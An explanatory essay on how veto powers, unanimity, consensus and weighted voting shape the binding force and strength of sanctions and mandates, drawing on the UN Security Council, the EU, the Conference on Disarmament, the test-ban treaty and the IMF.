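# How veto powers shape the strength of sanctions and binding mandates in international bodies

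## How international bodies take decisions, and why some members can block them

In an international body, a veto is a single member's power to stop a decision that otherwise has enough votes. The best-known vetoes belong to the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. But the question of who can block decisions comes up wherever states want a common body to act, such as by imposing sanctions, sending inspectors, or giving a mission its mandate (its tasks and powers). It has come up again in proposals for bodies to govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Whether and how a veto weakens sanctions and mandates depends a good deal on the body's other voting rules.

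### The organs of a treaty organisation

States usually create an international body by treaty, and many treaty organisations have the same three organs. A conference of all the parties meets at intervals, often once a year, to set policy and approve the budget. An executive council, a small group of member states, takes decisions between those meetings. A technical secretariat of international officials does the daily work and, in an arms-control body, includes the inspectors. The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded in 1919, already had an Assembly, a Council and a Secretariat. Three of the United Nations' six principal organs, the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Secretariat, correspond roughly to these.

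Each organ can have its own voting rule, so a state may hold a veto in one organ but not in another. In the General Assembly, every member has one vote, no member has a veto, and important questions need two thirds of those present and voting. But the Assembly can only make recommendations on peace and security.

A treaty gains legal force in three steps. Governments first sign it, which ends the negotiation but normally commits them to little. Each state then ratifies it, giving formal consent through the procedure its constitution prescribes, often a vote in parliament. Finally, the treaty enters into force and binds the states that have ratified it once a condition set in its text is met. Delegates signed the United Nations Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, but Article 110 required ratification by all five future permanent members and a majority of the other signatories before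 the Charter came into force. Any one of the five could therefore have prevented the organisation from coming into existence by not ratifying. Drafters can avoid giving any single state this power by requiring a number of ratifications without naming states, but the treaty may then take effect without the countries that matter most to it.

### Fifteen members, nine votes

The Security Council has fifteen members, five permanent and ten whom the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the Charter, procedural decisions need any nine votes, while all other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". That phrase is the entire legal basis of the veto, a word the article does not use.

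If fourteen members vote for a resolution and France votes against it, the resolution fails. Elected members can also block a resolution, but only if seven of them withhold their votes, leaving it with eight, one too few to pass.

Read literally, "concurring votes" would mean that all five permanent members must vote yes. In practice, an abstention has not counted as a veto since 1946, when the Soviet Union abstained on a question about Spain (Wouters and Ruys, 2005, *Security Council Reform*). The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official study of the Council's early practice, lists sixty-four apparently non-procedural decisions between 1946 and 1954 on which at least one permanent member abstained. When the Council recommended Israel for membership in 1949 with one permanent member abstaining, some elected members objected that the Council could not change the Charter through repeated practice.

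The point reached the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, two decades later, when the Council asked it for an opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it. The court's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971) rejected this argument because Council members had long and consistently treated voluntary abstention as no bar to adopting a resolution, the UN membership had generally accepted this, and a permanent member that wants to block a text "has only to cast a negative vote". Legal scholars still disagree about whether the practice interprets the Charter or modifies it, but either way a permanent member that dislikes a resolution can let it through without endorsing it.

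A permanent member's absence, like an abstention, does not block a resolution. The Soviet delegate boycotted the Security Council from January to August 1950 in protest over who held China's seat, and the Council passed its resolutions on the Korean War while he was away. The Soviet Union called them illegal, but the other members replied that an absence was like an abstention, and the resolutions stood.

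No veto applies to procedural decisions, so whether a proposal counts as procedural can determine whether it passes. Putting an item on the agenda and adjourning a meeting are procedural, but setting up a fact-finding body is harder to classify. In May 1948 the Council, which then had eleven members, considered a proposal to set up such a body on Czechoslovakia. Eight members voted to treat the proposal as procedural and two voted against. One of those two was a permanent member, and the French president of the Council ruled that this made the matter non-procedural. Six members voted to overrule him, one short of the seven needed. Lawyers call this manoeuvre the double veto, because a permanent member first vetoes the claim that a question is procedural and can then veto the proposal itself.

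The double veto did not always work. In September 1950 the Republic of China, which then held the Chinese seat, tried to use it to block an invitation to the People's Republic, but the Security Council's British president ruled against the attempt. He put the challenge to his ruling to a vote, nobody voted, and the ruling stood. The outcome evidently depended a lot on who was presiding. Wouters and Ruys report that nobody has used the double veto since 1959, thanks to an informal agreement among the five permanent members.

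Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which deals with peaceful settlement. Sanctions come under Chapter VII, which has no such requirement, so a permanent member may veto sanctions against itself. The International Court of Justice held that even under Chapter VI, the requirement applies only after the Council has determined that a dispute exists. Some delegates had already noticed in 1946 that a permanent member might veto that determination too.

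### What sanctions are, and which articles allow them

Sanctions are penalties short of armed force. Examples in Article 41 of the Charter include completely or partly cutting economic relations, transport, post and other communications, and severing diplomatic ties. An arms embargo or a freeze on a government's foreign assets would count.

Under Article 39 the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It then chooses its measures under Article 41. The veto applies to both steps because neither is procedural. Under Article 25 all UN members, including those not on the Council, have agreed to carry out its decisions, though not its recommendations. According to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the research organisation Security Council Report, the Council imposed sanctions on only two countries during the Cold War: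 Southern Rhodesia, from 1966, and South Africa, with an arms embargo in 1977.

On paper, League of Nations sanctions did not require a vote, unlike those of the UN. Under Article 16 of the League's founding treaty, a member that went to war in breach of its promises was deemed to have attacked all the others, which undertook to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. But Article 16 did not give any organ the job of deciding whether a breach had occurred. The UN Charter gives that job to the Security Council, which is why the Council's voting rule is so important for sanctions.

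### From a veto for everyone to a veto for five

Article 5 of the *Covenant of the League of Nations* (1919), published by UN Geneva, required every member represented at a meeting of the Assembly or the Council to agree to most decisions, so any one of them could block those decisions. Exceptions included procedural matters and the admission of new members, and under Article 15 the parties to a dispute could not stop the Council from reporting on it. Security Council Report blames the unanimity rule for the League's gridlock.

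The veto of 1945 narrowed an older and wider power, leaving it with five members. The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on the new rule at Yalta in February 1945. According to Time's *The Yalta Conference's Implications for the Future*, Stalin insisted throughout on being able to veto action against his own country or any other accused of aggression. The resulting "Yalta formula" required unanimity among the permanent members for both enforcement and peaceful settlement. Parties to a dispute had to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement.

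When some fifty governments met at San Francisco that April to finish the Charter, many could not tell what the formula covered. New Zealand asked the conference's four sponsors (China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) to explain it. Only the British replied at first, as Forde and Evatt (1945) told their government in Australia in *Forde and Evatt to Chifley*. The British delegate's personal view was that the veto would not block an inquiry into a dispute.

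The sponsors took a harder line in their joint statement of 7 June. They accepted that no permanent member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute, but argued that the veto had to apply from the investigation onwards because an investigation might start a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement.

### The argument at San Francisco

The sponsors had two main reasons for wanting a veto. One was that the great powers would not join without it. The League had suffered from the absence of the United States, and nobody wanted that to happen again. Tom Connally, a US senator and delegate, told the smaller states that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would have to add, "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy of the draft. This argument rests on bargaining power. It explains why the smaller states gave way, but it would have supported a broader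 or narrower veto equally well.

The other reason was the burden of enforcement. The permanent members would supply most of the force behind the Council's decisions, and the sponsors said that these states could not be expected to take on so serious a duty "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". Wouters and Ruys add that a decision against the will of one great power could damage its relations with the rest. Both arguments are strong when the Council might order military action but weaker when it only wants to investigate or propose terms, and the opposition focused its objections on those weaker cases.

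The leading critic of the veto was Herbert Vere Evatt, Australia's minister for external affairs. "We don't mind a veto on a shooting-match," he told reporters, because the big powers would do the shooting; "what we object to is a veto on a talking match." According to Dee, in *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter*, he was ready to let the great powers keep their veto over economic and military sanctions if they gave it up over conciliation. He and the sponsors disagreed about whether an inquiry is so closely linked to later enforcement that a state that would have to enforce should be entitled to block the inquiry.

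Other delegations objected on principle. Article 2 of the Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", which is hard to reconcile with letting any one of five members defeat all the others. Some called the arrangement victors' justice, and some warned that a fixed list of permanent members would tie the UN to the balance of power of 1945. The sponsors had little answer to the objection about equality. They replied that the League's rule had been even more obstructive, and that nobody should assume the permanent members would wilfully use their veto to obstruct the Council.

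Evatt put his proposal to a vote in committee, where he needed two thirds to change the sponsors' text, as he had explained to the acting prime minister on 11 June in *Evatt to Chifley* (Evatt, 1945). He reported the result in a second cable of the same title (Evatt, 1945), sent in the early hours of 13 June: ten for, twenty against, fifteen abstentions and five absent. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba had voted with Australia, while Belgium, Canada and India had abstained despite declaring their support for its general position. He called this "remarkable evidence of general approval" for his view. That reading is generous, since even with every abstaining and absent delegation he would have had only thirty votes out of fifty, short of two thirds. Still, a good many governments seem to have disliked the rule and chosen not to fight it. Article 27(3) passed by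 thirty votes to two, again with fifteen abstentions. France had earlier suggested a restriction much like Evatt's, but dropped the idea once it had a permanent seat.

### Why the rule is so hard to change

Evatt objected less to the veto on enforcement than to being unable to revise it later. He saw the Charter as a transitional document and proposed that amendments should pass if two successive Assemblies approved them by two-thirds majorities, with three of the five permanent members in favour. The Soviet Union wanted a permanent text. Dee writes that the American delegation had some sympathy but could not accept that other states might later alter a treaty that Congress had approved.

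Under Article 108, an amendment to the UN Charter needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly's members, and then ratification by two thirds of all UN members, including every permanent member of the Security Council. Article 109 allows for a general conference to review the Charter. No permanent member can veto the decision to hold one, because it requires only the votes of two thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council. But any changes the conference recommended would need the same ratifications as other amendments.

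Amending the Charter is difficult but possible. An amendment that the Assembly adopted in December 1963 and that came into force in August 1965 enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen and raised the threshold from seven votes to nine. This gave the elected members somewhat more weight. The previous six were too few to pass anything alone, but the current ten could in theory carry a resolution while all five permanent members abstained. The amendment left the requirement of concurring votes unchanged. Security Council Report expects no change to that requirement in the foreseeable future. Article 108 makes that a safe forecast, because a permanent member can block an amendment simply by not ratifying it, whereas a Council resolution can pass even if a permanent member abstains.

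## What makes a measure binding, and what makes it strong

A measure is binding if members have a legal duty to carry it out. It is strong if it requires something definite and burdensome, lasts long enough to matter, and has someone checking that members comply. People often confuse these two properties, but a measure can have either without the other, so a veto holder that accepts a binding text can still bargain for a weak one.

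### The Namibia test

Article 25 makes the Security Council's decisions binding, but the Charter does not explain how to recognise a decision. The International Court of Justice had to address this question in its 1971 opinion on Namibia. In Resolution 276 (1970), the Council had declared South Africa's continued presence in Namibia illegal and called upon all states to refrain from dealings inconsistent with that declaration. Those who denied that this call was binding argued that it only urged states to act, and that Article 25 covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

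The court rejected both arguments. Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions in general and stands outside Chapter VII. Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement decisions binding, so Article 25 would be superfluous if it covered nothing else. On the argument that the language only urged states to act, the court held that one has to examine each resolution separately, considering its terms, the discussions leading to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked, and any other circumstances that help determine its legal consequences.

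Applying this test, the court noted that the preamble to an earlier Council resolution on Namibia had referred to members' obligations under Article 25. It concluded that the key paragraphs of Resolution 276 bound every UN member, including any Council member that had voted against it.

The test assigns no weights to its four parts, so competent lawyers can apply it in good faith and disagree. Because an advisory opinion does not itself bind states, a government that reads a resolution differently is not defying a judgment.

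### Why the verb does not settle it

Each operative paragraph of a resolution (a numbered paragraph in which the Council acts) opens with a verb. The common verbs, from strongest to weakest in usual legal force, are "decides", "demands", "calls upon", "urges" and "encourages". "Decides" normally creates an obligation, while "urges" and "encourages" normally do not. "Calls upon" in most contexts invites action without requiring it. Most of the argument is over whether "demands" creates an obligation.

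This ranking is only a rule of thumb. Gruenberg's *An Analysis of United Nations Security Council Resolutions* counts more than 3,000 uses of "decides" up to the end of 2007, but in 960 resolutions the word introduced the closing formula that the Council would "remain seized of the matter", which keeps an item under consideration and obliges no state to do anything. "Calls upon", with 1,357 uses, is usually mild, but the paragraph about dealings with South Africa that the court held to be binding began with that phrase. Article 41 of the Charter also uses it, saying that the Council may "call upon" members to apply sanctions.

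Gruenberg's ranking is almost the reverse, with "decides" as the gentlest verb and "demands" as the strongest. In a student note that accuses the Council of bias against Israel, he used dictionary definitions and context to measure how much pressure each word puts on its target. His ranking is a poor guide to legal force, because a text can put great pressure on a state without creating a legal duty. He also found that the Council had used "demands" 805 times, most often to tell someone to stop fighting, a use that came into dispute in 2024.

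### The dispute over Resolution 2728

On 25 March 2024 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2728, which its ten elected members had drafted. It demanded an immediate ceasefire in Gaza for the month of Ramadan, "leading to a lasting sustainable ceasefire", and the immediate and unconditional release of all hostages. Fourteen members voted for it and the United States abstained. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then described the text as a "non-binding resolution", according to the verbatim record of the Council's *9586th meeting* (2024). The Chinese and Slovenian ambassadors said at the same meeting that Council resolutions are binding.

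South Korea had co-sponsored the resolution, but its representative also had doubts, saying that it might not be legally binding because the Council had neither used the word "decide" nor invoked Chapter VII. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, quotes this statement and disputes it. The resolution also lacked an express finding of a threat to the peace under Article 39. These omissions are at least evidence of the Council's intent, because most of its binding decisions have come under Chapter VII, as the legal journal JUSTICE noted about an earlier resolution on Israel. According to Describe the Facts' *What makes a UN decision binding* (2024), the US government added that the text imposed no new obligations on the parties, although it carried weight and they should implement it.

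Hannah Birkenkötter set out the opposing case on the day of the vote, in Verfassungsblog's *Why Today’s UN Security Council Resolution Demanding an Immediate Ceasefire* (2024). She argued that, after the Namibia opinion, a resolution can be binding without invoking Chapter VII or using the word "decides". The Council decides things that lie in its own power, such as sending observers. It cannot create a ceasefire by deciding that one exists, so it has to address those fighting, and "demands" is a natural verb for that. If "calls upon" could bind states over Namibia, it is hard to see why "demands", which is stronger, could not.

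The Namibia test seems to favour her side, though not on every point. The wording supports her, but the resolution cites no Charter article, which supports the Americans. The discussions are harder to assess because the court referred to those leading to a resolution, and most of the statements that the two camps quote came after the vote. Before the vote, Mozambique's ambassador introduced the draft on behalf of the elected members and called the situation in Gaza a clear threat to international peace and security. This is close to the language of Article 39 and helps the case that the resolution is binding. The private negotiations, where delegations might have said how they understood the text, left no public record.

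The claim about new obligations is only partly right. International law already prohibited taking hostages, as Sierra Leone's ambassador pointed out at the meeting. But no existing rule required the parties to stop fighting for Ramadan, so if the resolution is binding, that duty was new.

Article 25 of the UN Charter applies to UN members, which include Israel but not Hamas. The International Court of Justice held in its 2010 opinion on Kosovo that the Security Council's intended addressees must be identified case by case, and that a resolution's wording may be an important indicator, as Social Europe's *Gaza* explains. The Council addressed its ceasefire demand to "all parties", and Birkenkötter thinks it must have meant to include Hamas.

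The American reading had practical consequences whatever its legal merits. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said the resolution would not affect Israel's ability to keep fighting Hamas. The Times of Israel observed that Washington's interpretation seemed to carry more weight because the United States could block any attempt to sanction Israel for ignoring the text. This is hard to dispute as a description of practice, even though the Charter gives permanent members no special legal authority to interpret resolutions. A permanent member can abstain, deny that the resolution binds anyone, and still veto any later attempt to enforce it.

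Agreement on the law would not necessarily have stopped the war either. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group said in a story carried by Interaksyon that "many council resolutions flop regardless of their legal status" and that warring parties all over the world had ignored earlier ceasefire calls. Calling the resolution non-binding may have mattered more outside the Council. The legal scholar Aslı Bâli told Responsible Statecraft that it allowed the United States to defend supplying arms to Israel.

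Two years later the United States took the opposite side in a similar argument. In March 2026 the Council adopted Resolution 2817 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. It condemned Iran's strikes on the Gulf states and Jordan and demanded that Iran halt them, again without invoking Chapter VII. Safia Southey, in Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026), finds the American reliance on this text hard to reconcile with the American position in 2024. She cites law professor Eirik Bjorge's argument that "demands" has long carried mandatory force, including in a 2006 resolution on North Korean missile tests that did not invoke Chapter VII.

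The United States can, however, draw one distinction between the resolutions. Security Council Report's *S/RES/2817* (2026) records that the Council determined Iran's strikes were "a serious threat to international peace and security", a finding it had not made in Resolution 2728. A lawyer who thinks binding force depends on Article 39 could therefore hold that the later resolution binds and the earlier one does not, but a lawyer who thinks it depends on the missing word "decides" could not.

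### Five parts of strength

*The Concept of Legalization*, a well-known paper by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik and colleagues (2000), goes beyond whether a text binds and describes international arrangements along three dimensions. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states have given third parties, such as courts or inspectorates, to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes about it or add to it. Each is a matter of degree, and an arrangement can score high on one and low on the others.

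These authors asked how closely an arrangement resembles law, not how much it changes. States could accept a precise and binding rule, supervised by a court, that required only what they were already doing. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. Assessing a measure's strength therefore also requires considering how much it takes from those it binds and how long it lasts, because a severe measure that lapses in two weeks is easy to wait out.

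The following scale gives each of the five parts a score from 0 to 2.

| Part | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Urges or invites | Legal force unclear or disputed | Clearly binds |
| Precision | Sets only a general aim | Names the conduct but leaves its limits open | Gives lists, names, amounts or dates |
| Delegation | Each state judges its own conduct | A body under the members' control monitors or administers | An independent body can inspect, interpret or decide |
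| Cost | Little beyond what states would do anyway | Restricts a narrow range of trade or activity | Requires a major sacrifice of money, trade or policy |
| Duration | Ends within weeks | Ends on a set date unless renewed | Continues until the body ends it |

The scores are judgments, and someone else might well change a few of them by a point. They should stay separate, because adding them up would suggest that a long duration can make up for having no obligation, which it cannot. Each group of addressees needs its own scores, because a resolution often binds one state tightly and only encourages the rest.

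Resolution 2728 scores 1 for obligation, because there is a real dispute over whether it is binding, even if one side has the better argument. It scores 1 for precision and 0 for delegation. It scores 2 for cost, because it demanded that both sides stop fighting a war, and 0 for duration, because the ceasefire was for Ramadan, which had about fifteen days left when the Council voted.

### Two resolutions on Iran

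The Council adopted Resolution 1696 on Iran's nuclear programme on 31 July 2006 and Resolution 1737 on 23 December. People often describe 1696 as a warning and 1737 as the start of sanctions, which is accurate for most states but misleading for Iran.

In Resolution 1696 the Council demanded that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment and reprocessing, the two routes to material for a nuclear weapon. It invoked Article 40, which allows provisional measures, and stated in the preamble that it was acting to make the suspension mandatory. Iran was therefore already under a binding and fairly precise duty in July. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, was to report by 31 August on whether Iran had complied.

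The Council asked much less of other states. It called upon them to "exercise vigilance" and prevent transfers of anything that could contribute to Iran's enrichment or missile programmes, in accordance with their national laws. The Council said it intended to adopt "appropriate measures" under Article 41 if Iran did not comply by the deadline. It stressed that these measures would require further decisions, so no penalty would follow automatically and each permanent member could still veto the next step.

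Iran did not suspend enrichment, and the Council took that step in December. Resolution 1737 required all states to block the supply of listed nuclear and missile goods to Iran and to freeze the assets of twelve people and ten organisations named in an annex. It also set up a committee to oversee the measures. For states other than Iran, the two texts compare as follows.

| Part | Resolution 1696 | Resolution 1737 |
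|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 0: states "called upon" to be vigilant, under national law | 2: "decides that all States shall" |
| Precision | 1: anything that "could contribute" | 2: lists of goods, people and organisations |
| Delegation | 0: nobody monitors exporters | 1: a committee of Council members |
| Cost | 0: leaves exporters free to choose | 1: a narrow range of trade, plus asset freezes |
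| Duration | 2: no end date | 2: no end date |

The committee could examine alleged violations, rule on exemptions and add names to the list, but it gets only 1 for delegation because its members were the same fifteen states that sat on the Council. The cost to Iran is also modest, because Resolution 1737 left its oil trade alone and exempted equipment for light-water reactors, the type that Russia was building at Bushehr. The two resolutions tie on duration even though the open-ended measure in one of them is only a request for vigilance, so a total score would mislead.

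Resolution 1737 was also only partly binding. The Council called upon states to exercise vigilance over the travel of people involved in the nuclear programme, much as it had done for exports in July. A government had to freeze a listed scientist's bank account but could still let him into the country, as long as it notified the committee.

For Iran itself, obligation stays at 2 throughout. The Council extended the required suspension to heavy-water projects, another possible source of weapons material, but the main change was that Iran now faced sanctions for disobeying. Resolution 1737 provided for suspending the sanctions while Iran suspended enrichment and for ending them once the Council determined that Iran had complied. The sanctions were later removed and then restored in connection with the 2015 nuclear agreement.

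### Binding but vague, precise but voluntary

The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer is binding but constrains its parties very little. They "shall take appropriate measures" against activities that harm the ozone layer, and the word "shall" makes this an obligation. But the convention set no limit on any chemical, so a government that did very little could argue that it had taken the measures it judged appropriate. The convention would score 2 for obligation and 0 for precision. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added numerical limits, requiring industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the century.

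An outside body can sometimes make a vague duty more definite. The International Court of Justice found that states had to avoid dealings implying that South Africa's rule in Namibia was lawful. It left further measures to the UN's political organs but spelled out part of what the duty already meant. States could not make treaties with South Africa acting on Namibia's behalf, post consuls there, or enter economic dealings that might entrench South African authority. They could still recognise registrations of births, deaths and marriages, because refusing would hurt the inhabitants. Resolution 276 contained none of this detail, and the court could supply it because the Security Council had asked for an opinion.

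Russia raised a similar worry about vagueness shortly before the vote on Resolution 2728. A late change had replaced a "permanent" ceasefire with a "lasting" one, and the Russian ambassador objected that the new wording left "too much room for interpretation" and might let Israel resume operations after Ramadan. His amendment to restore "permanent" won only three votes. The text about Ramadan was precise enough that anyone could tell whether the fighting had stopped, but the text about what should follow was too vague for that with either adjective.

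The guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of now forty-eight governments that export nuclear technology, are an example of the reverse. They get 0 for obligation because they are not based on a treaty and each member applies them through its own export laws. But they list the controlled equipment and materials in technical detail, and members mostly follow them, despite lapses such as Russia's shipment of reactor fuel to India in 2001 over the objections of most other members. Members probably comply because the suppliers wrote the list themselves and each has an interest in not being undercut by the others.

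The Security Council took much of Resolution 1737's list of banned nuclear goods from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. Suppliers had followed these rules voluntarily for years, but the resolution made them legally binding on every UN member's trade with Iran, including the many members that had never joined the group.

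## The different forms of blocking power across organisations

A member has a veto if a decision fails without its consent even when every other member agrees. This distinguishes a veto from a swing vote, which an elected member of the Security Council has when six other members are already withholding support.

States can have a veto even when the treaty doesn't use the word or name who holds one. A unanimity rule gives every member a veto, and so does a custom of acting only by consensus. Where votes are weighted, a high threshold gives a veto to any member whose share is large enough to block a decision alone. If a treaty can enter into force only after every state on a list ratifies it, each of those states can block it.

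### Unanimity in the European Union

European Union sanctions are foreign policy decisions, which Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union requires the member states to make unanimously. Each of the twenty-seven can therefore veto new sanctions. Those on Russia also expire unless the members renew them every six months, which gives each government a regular chance to end them. Hungary has used both powers to bargain. In 2022 it accepted a ban on Russian oil only after the others exempted oil delivered by pipeline, and in January 2025 it withheld its agreement to a renewal until the European Commission, the EU's executive, gave assurances about energy supplies.

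EUR-Lex's *Abstention, constructive (positive abstention)* explains that, under Article 31, a member that abstains may make a formal declaration, after which it need not apply the decision but accepts that it commits the Union. The decision is not adopted if the states that do this represent at least a third of the members and a third of the Union's population. This lets a government stand aside from a measure it dislikes but can live with, although a government that wants to stop the measure can still block it by voting no.

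Changing the EU's unanimity rule is about as hard as changing the UN Charter. EU leaders can extend majority voting to more foreign policy decisions, except military ones, but only if they all agree. Removing unanimity from the treaty would also require every member's agreement. The Jacques Delors Institute (2026), a think tank, wrote in May that no leading European politician dared to propose that step. The institute would rather require a very high majority, short of unanimity, modelled on the one-third thresholds for declared abstentions.

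In December 2025 EU governments avoided the veto for one measure, the freeze on the Russian central bank's assets. The EU had frozen the assets in 2022, and Euronews (2025) put their value at €210 billion, most of it held in Belgium. One government's refusal to renew the freeze would have released the money. On 12 December the governments, voting in the Council of the EU, adopted a regulation that based the freeze on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article lets the Council take "measures appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority, which means at least fifteen of the twenty-seven members with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. No member can block such a vote alone, because a blocking minority must include at least four. Twenty-five members voted for the regulation and two against, according to LaPresse's *EU countries give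 green light to indefinite freeze on Russian assets* (2025).

The freeze now continues until a qualified majority ends it on a proposal from the Commission, so Hungary can no longer let it lapse. The Commission must carry out its first review by the end of 2026. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) lists three conditions for release: Russia must end its war, pay Ukraine reparations, and stop posing a serious risk to the EU's economy.

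Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister at the time, called the step unlawful, and some lawyers who do not share his politics agree. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly foreign policy, so the treaties require unanimity. The Council answers that the regulation deals with serious economic difficulties that Russia's war has caused inside the EU. The objection has some force, since neither the assets nor the reason for holding them changed between 11 and 13 December. Belgium, which voted for the regulation, reportedly joined Italy, Bulgaria and Malta in stating that it should not be a precedent for avoiding unanimity.

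A majority removed the veto over the measure on the Russian central bank's assets by putting it in a different category, much as in the Security Council's old arguments over what counts as procedural. The other sanctions on Russia still require unanimity, and Kreilinger warns that governments that opposed the change may retaliate by vetoing something else.

### Consensus in the Conference on Disarmament

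The Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that negotiates arms control treaties, decides by consensus. Members do not vote, and a proposal passes if none of them formally objects. Its passing therefore shows that no member chose to block it, but not that most members liked it.

In June 1996, the Conference on Disarmament was close to finishing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but its members were still arguing over which states would have to ratify it before it took effect. At a meeting on the evening of 26 June, the Mexican ambassador asked each delegation whether it could accept the strict clause under discussion. According to *Unfinished Business*, a history from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, the delegates thought he was asking only whether they had instructions to oppose it. Only India rejected the clause, although a large majority of the members had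 wanted something more flexible. China, Russia and the United Kingdom insisted on a strict clause and seemed willing to give up the treaty if they didn't get one. Because the Conference worked by consensus, that willingness counted for more than the majority's preferences.

In August, India then used its own veto to block the finished text, which prevented the Conference from sending the treaty to the UN General Assembly, as IPS's *Nuclear Test Ban Will Come Before United Nations* (1996) reported. Because India's veto applied only to the Conference, Australia could submit the same text directly to the Assembly, which does not need consensus. The Assembly adopted the treaty in September by 158 votes to three, with India, Bhutan and Libya against.

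### Forty-four vetoes in one clause

The Assembly could not bring the treaty into force by adopting it. Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all forty-four states named in an annex have ratified it. Any one of these states can therefore keep the whole treaty from taking effect by not ratifying.

The drafters knew they were giving individual states the power to block the treaty. China, Russia and the United Kingdom wanted to ensure that it bound India, Israel and Pakistan as well as the five recognised nuclear powers. The British government told its parliament that the ban could not be fully effective without them. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman of the talks, arrived at forty-four states by taking those that were participating in the Conference and also appeared on lists of countries with nuclear reactors. That formula left out Iraq, which suited the United States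 because it did not want Saddam Hussein to gain leverage by threatening not to ratify.

Ramaker had proposed a softer version earlier in June. If the strict condition was still unmet after five years and at least seventy-five states had ratified, the treaty would have come into force automatically unless one of them asked for a conference. The conference could then have brought it into force by a two-thirds majority. China, Russia, Pakistan and the United Kingdom rejected the idea outright. The final treaty allows only a conference that may discuss how to speed up ratification but cannot waive the requirement.

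India complained that the clause made a treaty it had refused depend on its signature, and its representative argued that no country should lose its right to consent voluntarily (United Nations, 1996). Legally, India kept that right, and it has stayed out of the treaty. Malaysia's objection has held up better. It said in the Assembly debate that the article weakened the treaty and left it legally inoperative (United Nations, 1996).

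Thirty years on, nine of the forty-four are missing:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

Indonesia was the most recent of the forty-four to ratify, in February 2012, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty. Tonga's ratification in 2026 raised the number of parties to 179, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported, but it brought the treaty no closer to taking effect because Tonga is not one of the forty-four. Nine of those states have yet to ratify, so no single government could bring the treaty into force by changing its mind, and each can point to the other eight's failure to ratify.

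Although the treaty remains blocked, its preparatory organisation had certified 293 of the 321 planned monitoring stations by the end of 2025. These stations detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive traces. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. There have been fewer than a dozen nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed to this decline, because several of the nuclear powers had stopped testing before it was finished.

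### Weighted votes at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic crisis, gives each member votes largely in proportion to its quota, or core financial contribution. Major policy decisions need 85 per cent of the total. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), the United States has 16.49 per cent. If all 190 other members support a proposal and the United States does not, the proposal gets

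100 − 16.49 = 83.51 per cent

and fails by 1.49 points. In general, a member has a veto when its share is greater than 100 minus the threshold. At 85 per cent that means a share above 15, which only the United States has. Other members can block a major decision by combining their votes, but they have to stay together to do it.

Most everyday decisions, including the approval of loans, need only half the votes, so the United States has no veto over them. According to the IMF's (2016) list of special majorities, changing quotas, selling gold, amending the founding agreement and expelling a member all need 85 per cent of the votes, while suspending a member's voting rights needs 70 per cent. The United States can therefore block any member's expulsion, including its own, but to block a suspension it would need partners with more than 13.5 per cent of the votes.

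A higher threshold would not necessarily make the United States more powerful. At 95 per cent, Japan and China would also have vetoes, with about 6 per cent of the votes each, and at 100 per cent every member would have one. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites work by Dennis Leech on power indices, which measure how often a member's vote turns a losing side into a winning one. The American index falls steeply as the threshold rises. A veto lets a state block action, so a state that wants the institution to act may be worse off when many others hold one.

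The majority is calculated from the total voting power of the membership, not the votes cast, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. This gives the US Congress a strong position, because American law requires its authorisation for a change in the American quota. In 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that gave emerging economies more weight. Congress took more than five years to approve it, as Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform* recounts, and the reform lacked the majority it needed until then. Members with 94.04 per cent of the votes had accepted it by January 2016, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017). Without the American share, the figure would have been below 80 per cent.

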